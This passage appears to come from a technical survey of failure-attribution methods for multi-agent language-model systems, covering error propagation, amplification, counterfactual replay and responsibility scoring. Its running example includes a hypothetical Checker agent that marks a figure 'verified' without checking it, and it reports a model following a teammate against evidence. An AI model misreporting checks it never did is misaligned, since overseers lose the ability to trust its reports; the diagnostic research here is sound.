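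The "corrected" label keeps EMFA from attributing a failure to errors that did no lasting harm. Such errors are common. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. These errors can mislead human annotators too. In 11 of the 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin later than the benchmark's annotators did. In most of these, the annotators had picked a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

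#### Loops

A backward search can miss loops. Suppose an agent opens the same broken web page ten times and then gives up. The ten attempts yield no information for a later step to use, so no arrows lead from them to the final answer. EMFA therefore searches the whole log for loops. A language model compares the goal, actions and results of each round to see whether the agents made progress.

For each loop, EMFA looks for the earliest step that started it or kept it going. It also considers whose fault the loop was. An orchestrator may have given a bad instruction, or another agent may have failed to carry out a good one.

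#### Why the source may not be the decisive error

EMFA uses the term "propagation source" for the step where a chain of deviations starts, and does not assume that this step is the decisive error. The two can differ when a run contains a second error sufficient to cause the failure or gets stuck in a loop. They can also differ when the agents corrected the deviation, because repairing its source would then not change the outcome.

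An agent's limitations can also start a chain without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the Searcher reports that a page did not load, and an orchestrator immediately ends the run with a guess. The chain starts with the missing page, but the Searcher reported the problem correctly and another attempt might have worked. The decisive error is the orchestrator's choice to stop. EMFA has a rule for this case. It also has rules for distinguishing the author of a faulty plan from the agent that carried it out, and a faulty reading from the material it was based on. The last rule would help it choose the Reader over the Searcher.

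The identified source also depends on the reconstructed graph. If EMFA missed the arrow s2→s4, for example, the Checker might appear to have invented the figure.

#### Results

Liao and colleagues tested EMFA on Who&When with GPT-4o and without the correct answers. They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Hand-crafted logs: agent accuracy | Hand-crafted logs: step accuracy | Generated logs: agent accuracy | Generated logs: step accuracy |
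|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| No candidates from loops | 55.2% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| No candidates from propagation | 27.6% | 1.7% | 21.4% | 13.5% |
| Model picks candidates directly | 53.4% | 19.0% | 42.1% | 29.4% |

Tracing propagation is the more important part of EMFA. Without it, EMFA found the right step in only one of the 58 hand-crafted logs. The value of looking for loops is harder to judge. Without the loop search, step accuracy on the generated logs fell by 17 points, which is surprising because those logs have only 5 to 10 steps, which leaves little room for repetition.

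Part of the explanation may be that full EMFA considers up to four candidates, while the versions with one branch consider only two. Four candidates can cover half of a short log or more, so the full version is more likely to include the right step by chance. This effect should be weaker in long logs, and leaving out the loops did lower step accuracy by only one run on the hand-crafted ones. But it lowered agent accuracy by eleven runs, so the loops probably do carry useful information about which agent was responsible. A fairer test would have given every version the same number of candidates.

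EMFA also did worse with three newer open-weight models. On the generated logs, their step accuracy was about 40%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The method's instructions may suit GPT-4o particularly well.

### Comparing steps with what should have happened

EMFA judges a step mainly by what came before it. Two other methods first work out how the task should have gone, which can expose an error that every later agent accepted.

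*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) presents CHIEF, which divides a run into subtasks and writes a test for each one. The test states the subtask's goal, what it needs from earlier work, which evidence the agents should check, and what counts as success. CHIEF then goes through the subtasks from last to first and examines individual agents and steps only in the subtasks that fail their tests. In the market-report run, a test for the reading subtask might require the sales figure to match the report, and the Reader's message would fail it.

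Once CHIEF has a list of suspicious steps, it checks whether each one received bad input. If the input was sound, the error began at that step. If not, CHIEF follows the data back to the step that first turned good input into a bad result. In loops, it attributes the error to the orchestrator if the orchestrator kept giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, or to the other agent if the orchestrator tried sensible alternatives. Finally, it drops any error that the agents later corrected.

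In the paper's opening example, the orchestrator notes at step 14 that a five-minute walk is required, the web-browsing agent overlooks this requirement at step 16, and the failure appears at step 19. The browsing agent can cause this failure without stating anything false, so a search for false claims might miss the omission. A test that includes the requirement can catch it.

Without the correct answers, CHIEF's step accuracy on Who&When was 29.3% for the hand-crafted logs and 45.6% for the generated ones. To divide up a task, CHIEF looks up human-written solutions to similar questions (excluding the one under investigation) in GAIA and AssistantBench, the two collections that Who&When draws on. A company tracing failures in its own agents would need to build a similar library. CHIEF also relies on tests written by a language model, and a wrong test can send the search to the wrong subtask.

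*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives its expectations from the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the failed answer, and deliberately ignores the steps in between. After an early mistake, the rest of a run may be perfectly consistent, so a model that reads the log first may rely on the same false assumption as the agents.

FALAT then uses these expectations to pick out suspicious steps, and labels the link between each pair.

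| Label | Meaning | What FALAT does |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The later step builds on the earlier one | Traces the blame to the earlier step if that step was wrong |
| Error shift | The later step adds a new error or changes an old one | Keeps the later step as a candidate |
| Correction | The later step fixes the earlier error | Drops the earlier step if the error goes no further |
| Redundancy | The later step repeats or rechecks something without new evidence | Drops the repetition |
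| Dead end | Nobody uses the earlier step's output | Drops the earlier step |
| No influence | The later step does not depend on the earlier one | Passes no blame between them |

It ranks the remaining steps, checks the top three, and compares the best match with the two steps on either side in case one of those fits better.

FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on the generated logs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones, each with a different language model. When Rafi and colleagues counted any answer within five steps of the label as correct, the 29.1% rose to 49.1%. An answer that close would help someone reading a log of 100 steps, but it narrows the search very little in a log of 16. In tests with GPT-5.4 Mini, removing the link labels lowered step accuracy by 4.7 points on the generated logs and 3.4 on the hand-crafted ones. FALAT also reads the log in separate blocks, which Rafi and colleagues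 acknowledge can hide links between distant steps. Such links are most likely in long runs, where the origin is often far from the symptom. A graph may also help most in long runs, since the gains in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) came mainly from errors later in the log, which have more steps before them.

The redundancy label would cause a different problem in the market-report run. The Checker added no evidence, so FALAT would probably drop it from its list. That is right for finding the origin, but it would hide the Checker's role as an amplifier. *CASPIAN* (2026), a system for detecting attacks that spread between agents, treats the origin and the amplifier as separate targets and scores how well it finds each.

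## Measuring which agents and links amplify an error

Finding the Reader's mistake explains where the wrong sales figure came from. To explain why the figure ended up in print looking well supported, an investigator also has to find the agents and links that amplified it. The three forms of amplification (spread, growth and unearned credibility) require different evidence.

| Form | Example | What the graph shows | What the investigator must measure |
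|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | The Reader's figure reaches both the Analyst and the Checker | Which later steps drew on the error's source | Which of those agents accepted the error |
| Growth | A wrong sales figure leads to a far more wrong profit | Nothing | The size or consequences of the error before and after the step |
| Unearned credibility | The Checker adds "verified" | Whether the supporting messages share an origin | How much more the next agent believed the claim |

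An error can grow even when no agent makes a new mistake. Suppose each unit earns $10 and the company has fixed costs of $40 million. If the Analyst receives the correct sales figure of 4.2 million units, it calculates a profit of $2 million. If it receives 42 million instead, the same correct calculation gives $380 million. The sales figure is 10 times too high, but the profit is 190 times too high. The arrows would be the same if the profit were also only 10 times too high, so the investigator has to compare the values. The consequences can also grow while the number stays the same, for instance if another agent orders parts for 42 million units.

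A claim can gain credibility when an agent passes it on without the doubts attached to it. If the Reader had written "probably 42 million, but the scan is blurred" and the Analyst had passed on "42 million", later agents would have seen a firm figure. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls this effect confidence laundering. An investigator could look for it by scoring the confidence of a claim before and after each hand-off. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses such scores in its hallucination rate, which counts an unsupported claim more heavily if the agent states it confidently. But passing a score to the next agent may not be enough because, as *LProp* (2026) points out, a score leaves out the alternatives that the agent would need to revise the judgement.

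### How a false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues, whose lineage graph follows single claims, also built a mathematical model of how one false claim spreads. It uses a graph of agents, in which an arrow from *j* to *i* means that agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output. The model has three main quantities:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim in round *t*.
- β is the probability that a neighbour who holds the claim gets agent *i* to adopt it in one round.
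- δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, whether through checking, self-correction or forgetting.

An agent escapes the claim in a given round only if every neighbour fails to pass it on. If those attempts are independent, their chances of failure multiply, so the chance of adoption is

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)),

where the product covers every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. Adding the agents that already hold the claim gives

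*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*).

Suppose the Writer in the market-report run independently believes each copy of the wrong figure with probability 0.5. The Analyst's forecast and the Checker's approval each count as a copy, so the Writer accepts the figure with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A third copy would raise this to 0.875. But the first two copies come from the same misreading, so the second raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 without adding evidence.

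Assuming independence can also make the model overestimate the spread. Suppose instead that the Reader misreads the figure in half of all runs and the other agents believe everything they read. The Analyst and the Checker then each have the error in half of all runs, and the formula again gives the Writer a 0.75 probability of having it. The true probability is 0.5, because the Analyst and the Checker are wrong in the same runs.

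#### The threshold for runaway spread

While few agents hold the claim, the model is approximately linear:

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*).

Here **s**(*t*) lists the probabilities for all the agents, *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* is a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. How fast the claim multiplies as it circulates depends on the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*), which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. The model predicts runaway spread if

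βρ(*A*) > δ,

which means that agents pass the claim on faster than they drop it.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from runs with five agents. The values of ρ(*A*) below follow from the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (four agents exchange messages with a central one) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
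| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The chain never meets the threshold because it has no loops, but the claim still reached 92% of the agents in a single pass down the chain. A message dependency graph has no loops either, so its spectral radius is always 0. To apply the threshold, an investigator first has to merge all of each agent's steps into one node.

The estimates are weak evidence of how well agents correct errors. In these runs, the "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as holding it if its output contained the exact code. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and a δ near zero is unsurprising. The close fit is also weak evidence for the model, because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match four points on each curve.

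#### The measured curves

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a moved data source into one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six frameworks, each with three or four agents. In chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), the share of agents relying on the notice rose one step at a time. In stars (LangGraph and CrewAI), it jumped once the central agent adopted the notice and sent it to the others. Where all the agents shared one conversation (AutoGen and CAMEL), almost all of them relied on it by the third message. The share ended at 100% in five of the six frameworks and averaged 89% in LangChain, even though some of the teams included a reviewer.

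These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary errors spread, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. In most settings, a false claim inserted as a plain message rarely reached the final output.

In the star layouts, an error that began with the central agent reached 100% of the system, while one that began with another agent reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If these are shares of the four agents, the starting agent often failed to adopt the error, since a single agent would count as 25%. In that case, the gap comes partly from how often the starting agent accepted the notice.

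Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Their evidence is the number of contaminated rounds before a correction, which was 1.0 for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. That number would grow with almost any delay, so it doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

### What repetition does to belief

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* provides data for checking the "one minus a product" formula. It measured how often language models accepted false claims about invented people after reading one or more identical reports from different news outlets. If each report had the same independent chance of convincing the model, the acceptance rate after one report would predict the rate after several.

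| Model | 1 report | 3 copies, formula | 3 copies, measured | 10 copies, formula | 10 copies, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Three copies persuaded the two small models far more than the formula predicts, but ten copies persuaded them less than three did. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded less to repetition than the formula predicts. No single β therefore fits any of these models well.

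The apparent number of sources also affected how often the models accepted false claims. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The Writer seemed to have two sources, which is more dangerous than seeming to have one.

A second report isn't always worthless, though. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for *k* equally reliable reports whose errors follow a normal distribution and have correlation *r*. Together they are worth

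*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent reports. Two exact copies (*r* = 1) are worth one report, and two independent reports (*r* = 0) are worth two. Suppose the Checker had opened the sales report, and the errors in its reading and the Reader's had a correlation of 0.7. The two readings would then have been worth about 1.18 independent ones.

Telling agents to count each source once can therefore make their answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on 2,976 puzzles with known correct probabilities, in which two sources each produced three reports. When reports from the same source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but more accurate when reports from the same source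 were exact copies. A graph can show that agents share a source, but an investigator also needs to know how independently they worked from it.

### Links that can correct an error

The same link between agents can pass on one error and expose another, but in the spreading formula, reading another agent that might hold the error can only raise the chance of adopting it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two effects for each exchange, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender. Each effect adjusts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the receiver is wrong. If a wrong sender raises the log-odds, the receiver probably adopted the error, and if a wrong sender lowers them, the receiver probably noticed and corrected it.

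Nobody knows in advance whether the sender was right, so the method weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk of error. It repeats this calculation for each agent in order, from first to last. It works only on finished runs because it assesses each exchange partly from the receiver's reply.

The method's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Using the exchanges between agents raised this score by a modest amount, about 0.05 on average, compared with using the receiver's text alone. The tests used small models in groups of four agents. The estimated effects are statistical associations, so they don't prove that a particular message caused an error.

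### REPA: from single agents to the whole system

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how strongly each agent responds to wrong input, then combine the measurements to predict the effect on the final output. Their method, called REPA, has four steps:

1. The researchers run a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an added error. They keep everything else the same.
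2. A language model, called the observer, compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.
3. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate two sets of weights for each agent. One set, *A*, predicts how much the agent's input changes when the added error or earlier agents' outputs change. The other, *M*, predicts how much the agent's output changes when its input changes.
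4. To predict the effect of a new error, they measure the difference where the error enters and apply the weights to one agent after another. They use predicted values for all the later agents, so they don't need to see what those agents wrote.

For agent *v*, the predictions are

input difference = *A*ᵥ × (added error and differences in earlier outputs)

output difference = *M*ᵥ × (input difference).

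Separate weights help distinguish an agent whose output changed a lot because it received a lot of wrong material from one that overreacted to a little. The researchers estimate both sets of weights with ridge regression, which fits the data while keeping the weights small, and they don't allow negative weights.

Multiplying *M* by the relevant part of *A* gives the strength of one link. REPA also gives each action its own node, so the total effect is a sum over the graph's paths. Take a single category of error and these invented strengths for the market-report run:

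| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| s2→s3 (Reader to Analyst) | 0.8 |
| s2→s4 (Reader to Checker) | 1.0 |
| s3→s5 (Analyst to Writer) | 0.5 |
| s4→s5 (Checker to Writer) | 0.7 |
| s5→s6 (Writer to Editor) | 1.0 |

The path through the Analyst contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.4, and the path through the Checker contributes 1.0 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7. The total is 1.1, so a difference of 0.2 in the Reader's output becomes 0.22 in the published text. Without the Checker's path, the difference in the published text would be only 0.08. REPA doesn't require the two paths to be independent, which avoids one weakness of the spreading model.

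However, a difference isn't always an error. If the Checker noticed the problem and wrote a correction, its output would also differ from the normal run, and REPA would add that difference to the rest. Yu and colleagues have the observer score error severity separately to distinguish corrections from new errors, but REPA predicts differences.

#### How well REPA predicts

The main tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and covered six ways of organising the agents, including chains, debates and voting. The researchers compared REPA with direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the initial one and ignores the agents in between. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the method orders all the test conditions correctly. It also gives the average error in the predicted size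 of the difference.

| Agents' model | Correlation, REPA | Correlation, direct | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

REPA is much better at ranking conditions by how strongly they pass on errors, but barely better at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.23 is large. A developer could use REPA to choose the safer of two designs, but shouldn't rely on its estimate of the size of the effect.

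Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 150 questions in each of ten settings. Seven settings are subjects, such as DNA, the Roman Empire and blockchain, and the other three contain questions that combine several facts. Each setting uses 100 questions to estimate the weights, 20 to check them and 30 to test them. REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across settings. Again, a good ranking didn't guarantee accurate sizes. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39.

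The scores depend on which model is the observer. On factual errors, the observer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed well with a reference that combined GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it agreed less on hallucination (0.60). The main predictions also came from an older scoring procedure that this check doesn't cover. In that procedure, the observer received information about the planted error and an instruction not to use it as evidence, but the information could still have influenced its scores.

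The experiments suggest that a single error often spreads less than the tests by Xie and colleagues imply. A factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. However, the two studies measured different things, and an agent can repeat a false claim without affecting the final answer.

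#### Separating inherited problems from new ones

A related version of REPA estimates how much of an agent's poor performance began with that agent. It predicts the decline in the agent's work based on declines in earlier agents' work, then subtracts that prediction from the total decline. If the Writer's score falls by 0.8 and the predicted decline is 0.7, an estimated 0.1 began with the Writer.

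To test this, the researchers disabled one agent so that it returned a placeholder instead of an answer. REPA identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. In a repair test, restoring the original instructions of one agent selected by REPA raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. A placeholder is easier to recognise than a plausible false claim, so these results may not carry over to errors like the Reader's.

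REPA's estimates also helped decide where to send extra documents. Compared with giving no documents, giving them to one selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens.

REPA needs many paired runs (Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent), so it shows how a system tends to respond to errors. An investigator with only one failed run can't use it unless somebody has already measured that system.

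### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

Some links amplify an error by passing on a message that changes an answer the receiving agent would otherwise have gotten right. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, using teams of two in which one agent drafts an answer and the other reviews it. They kept the question and the reviewer's evidence the same and changed only the message. The reviewer saw either no message, the original message or a version with the opposite conclusion.

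The study covered five benchmarks and five reviewer models. It counted a reviewer as able to answer a question alone if the reviewer was right in at least two of three attempts without a message. Reviewers abandoned their right answer in 297 of the 2,667 cases that met this standard (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries.

The overall rate understates the effect of wrong messages because it includes cases where the message was right. On HotpotQA, when the message was wrong and the reviewer could answer correctly on its own, GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 17 of 64 cases. In a matching test without the message, it did so once.

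In 77 of 82 audited cases (94%), the reviewer adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. Reversing a message's conclusion also moved the answers in the corresponding direction. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence of a correct message. On one set of questions, this made GPT-4o-mini answer incorrectly in 12 of 48 cases. On database queries, the same edit had almost no effect.

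Gong and colleagues then tried several ways to protect the reviewer:

| Change | Result when the message was wrong |
|---|---|
| Point out exactly where the message conflicts with the evidence | The largest gain among the warnings and edits |
| Remove the message | Accuracy up by 2 to 11 points |
| Remove the message and use another reviewer model | Accuracy up by 22 to 31 points |
| Warn that the message may contain errors | A smaller gain |
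| Call the sender an unverified tool, or don't name it | No significant change |
| Tell the reviewer to put the evidence first | No significant change |
| Have the reviewer answer before reading the message | Little protection |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | No reliable improvement |

The successful changes require knowing which messages are wrong, and removing correct ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. A system that removes suspicious messages therefore needs a good error detector. On database queries, where 61% of the original messages were wrong, about two thirds of the flagged messages would have to be wrong to keep accuracy from falling. On a set of questions where only 13% of the messages were wrong, 94% of the flagged messages would have to be wrong.

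These reviewers had complete and correct evidence, which real agents often lack. Every question also had a definite answer, so the rates may differ for reports, plans and other open-ended work.

### Did the agent err or only carry the error?

When a reviewer copies a wrong answer, a graph shows it inheriting the error. The reviewer can reasonably be called a carrier, because the false information came from another agent and the reviewer would have been right without it. Trusting other agents can also be sensible. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the help and harm from messages to reviewers with evidence almost cancelled out overall, but where most messages were right, removing them all made the results worse.

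But these reviewers had enough evidence to reject the message, and some rejected it far more often than others. Kimi K2.6 gave up its right answer in 3 of 70 HotpotQA cases with a wrong message, compared with 17 of 64 for GPT-4o-mini. An investigator who looks only at the sender would miss the option of changing the receiver's model. The receiver may also contribute to the error, since models adopt a wrong answer more readily if they already find it plausible, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

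The answer should depend on what information the agent had and what its job was. The Analyst received only "42 million" and had to make a forecast, so it carried the error. The Writer made its own mistake by ignoring the correct report, but it did not originate the wrong figure. The Checker had only the Reader's message, but its job was to check the figure, and it claimed to have done so. It therefore amplified the sales error and also originated a new falsehood, the word "verified".

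A purely statistical test can miss such failures. If the Checker approves everything it receives, a method that learns from the Checker's past behaviour will treat the approval as normal and attribute the bad result to the Reader. REPA's test for new problems has this weakness, because its weights describe how agents usually respond. The investigator also needs a standard for how an agent in that role should respond.

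The agents' own explanations may not settle the matter either. Gong and colleagues examined 60 step-by-step explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 in cases where a wrong message had replaced a right answer. In nearly all of them, the model cited the relevant evidence and then followed the message. In one, DeepSeek had to say which of two film directors was from the United States. It noted that one was born in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks" the other, who was born in Hong Kong, but followed the teammate "for consistency". A tracing method that relied on citations would link this answer to the evidence, although the answer came from the teammate's message.

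## Testing a suspected origin by correcting it and rerunning

A message dependency graph shows where an error could have travelled, and a replay can test whether a given message mattered. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for multi-agent systems, treats each attribution as a hypothesis to test by replay.

To test the Reader's message in the market-report run, an investigator would:

1. restore the run to the point just before s2
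2. replace "42 million" with "4.2 million"
3. let the Analyst, the Checker, the Writer and the Editor act again
4. check the published figure
5. repeat the rerun several times, both with the correction and with the original message

### Restoring the run

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a replay system for agent teams. SymTrace records every request that the agents send to a model or a tool, along with the reply. To replay a run, it restarts the team's software, checks that each request matches the original, and answers it from the record. At the chosen step, it inserts the correction and starts sending requests to the live models and tools, so the replay can differ from the original run only from that step on.

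An investigator can also hold some later events fixed, for example by reusing the recorded tool results. This takes fewer resources than calling the tools again and avoids repeating actions such as sending an email. But it hides any effect the correction would have had by changing a tool's results. If the Searcher had used a bad query, correcting it would make no difference, because the replay would still return the old report.

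The correction has to undo everything the error changed. If the Reader also saved "42 million" in a shared note and the investigator corrects only the message, the Analyst may still pick up the wrong figure from the note. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against pairing a corrected history with a damaged environment, because the agents would not normally meet that combination.

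The correction also shouldn't contain more than the agent could have known. *AgenTracer* (2025) labels decisive errors by replacing agents' actions with guidance from an oracle, a source that knows the right action. If that guidance gave away the answer to the whole task, inserting it at almost any step could make the run succeed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs, guards against this by allowing one replacement tool call and removing or shortening its free text, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent instructions.

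Even a carefully restored state can be missing something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but when tools failed 20% of the time, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved states had omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed, and saving that position removed every difference.

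This experiment used a fixed set of actions instead of a language model, and its final outcomes never differed, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. An investigator should therefore first replay the run unchanged and compare each step with the log. Before every correction, Canale and Soulis make this comparison up to the chosen step, which is easier for them because their simulated shop has no randomness.

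### Why one rerun is not enough

Language models can answer the same input differently even at temperature 0, the least random setting. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes this partly to providers processing requests in batches, because batch size affects rounding in the model's arithmetic. When Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed multi-agent runs from the start at temperature 0, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Replay with SymTrace raised this to 81%.

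Suppose 20% of unchanged reruns succeed. An investigator tries a useless correction at each of six steps and reruns each one once. The chance that at least one correction seems to work is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

If the investigator instead reruns each correction five times and requires at least four successes, a useless correction passes with probability

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007.

The chance that at least one of the six passes is then about 4%.

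The investigator also needs to know how often unchanged reruns succeed. Canale and Soulis measure the effect of a correction as

success rate with the correction − success rate with the original step,

using five reruns for each rate. Their test set contained 62 failed runs of single agents in a simulated online shop. They had already excluded runs that often succeeded when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. Even so, repeating the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 28% of the time. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, proposed corrections that raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points.

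Without this comparison, a faultless early step can seem responsible. Suppose the Reader misreads the figure in half of all attempts. Rerunning from s1 makes the Reader try again, so half of the reruns succeed, although the Searcher made no mistake. Shah, who redraws steps at random instead of correcting them, therefore chooses the latest step at which a new attempt still improves the outcome. That step may come long after the origin. In the market-report run, it could be the Writer's step, if the Writer sometimes noticed the correct report on a second attempt.

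Random outcomes also complicate the definition of the decisive error, which assumes that a correction either rescues a run or doesn't. In one ReplayRCA run, an agent handling a late-delivery complaint failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five reruns of each version succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none with the original step.

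Step 34 is the first step to qualify if a rescue means success in more than half of reruns, but only step 43 qualifies if it means success in at least 80%. Five reruns are also too few to tell which steps qualify, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Some failures don't begin at any particular step. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from a given point with its chance of failing from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point from which failure was more likely than from the start. In five, failure was already likely at the start, and the other seven gave unstable results.

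### When either of two messages is enough

Suppose either the Analyst's forecast or the Checker's approval is enough for the Writer to treat 42 million as the actual sales figure. Correcting s4 here means removing the unsupported word "verified".

| Corrected step | What happens | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| s2, Reader | The Analyst and the Checker receive 4.2 million | Right |
| s3, Analyst | The Checker's approval still convinces the Writer | Wrong |
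| s4, Checker | The Analyst's forecast still convinces the Writer | Wrong |
| s5, Writer | The Writer uses the Searcher's report | Right |
| s6, Editor | The Editor corrects the figure before publication | Right |
| s3 and s4 together | Nothing convinces the Writer of the wrong figure | Right |

Correcting any one of s2, s5 and s6 makes the run succeed, so the test can't identify the origin by itself. Selecting s2 also requires the "earliest step" rule.

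The test also clears the Checker, which amplified the error, because the Writer would have accepted the forecast anyway. It clears the Analyst for the same reason. But correcting both messages rescues the run, so together they mattered.

The result for s4 also depends on which correction the investigator makes. If the investigator had the Checker open the report and write "The report says 4.2 million", the Writer might reject the wrong figure despite the forecast. That correction tests whether the Checker could have prevented the failure, whereas removing the false approval tests only whether the approval did harm.

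Repeated reruns can detect the Checker's influence if the Writer doesn't always adopt the figures it reads. In the adoption model, where each copy of the wrong figure independently leads the Writer to adopt it with probability 0.5, removing s4 lowers the chance of adoption from 0.75 to 0.5. But with five reruns of each version, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.30, which is larger than the 0.25 difference. An investigator would need about 58 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

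Shah's software can also divide responsibility between steps, using the Shapley value from game theory. A step's Shapley value is the average amount its error adds to the probability of failure, over every order in which the errors could be introduced. In the adoption model, the Checker's error adds 0.5 if it comes before the Analyst's and 0.25 if it comes after, so its share is 0.375. The Analyst's share is the same, and the two add up to the full 0.75 probability of failure. If either message alone were always enough to convince the Writer, each step's share would be 0.5.

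The number of combinations doubles with each step and exceeds a billion for a run of 30 steps, so the software tests only a sample. In an artificial example where failure required errors at both of two steps, the software assigned the steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples.

Many real failures need more than one correction. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) replayed 298 failed runs of a coding agent. Correcting the step that a language model had diagnosed as faulty fixed 50.3% of them, and allowing up to five corrections raised this to 67.1%. They counted a repair only if it worked in two replays. If replays succeeded by luck 20% of the time, a useless correction would pass both only 4% of the time.

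### Replaying a run or predicting the result

An investigator can ask a language model to read the log and predict what would have happened after a correction, instead of rerunning the agents. EMFA's final check works this way.

| | Replay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A saved state, the same models and tools that one can reset | A log |
| Cost | Several partial runs for each correction | As little as one model call for each correction |
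| Main assumption | The restored run matches the original | The model can predict how the agents and tools would respond |

Replay quickly becomes expensive. Testing every step of a 30-step run, with five corrected and five unchanged reruns each, would generate

10 × (29 + 28 + … + 1 + 0) = 4,350

new steps, as many as 145 complete runs. A graph reduces the cost by limiting the tests to a few likely ancestors of the failure. Replaying only a few steps past the correction is cheaper still, but in the TraceElephant tests that raised step accuracy by only about three points.

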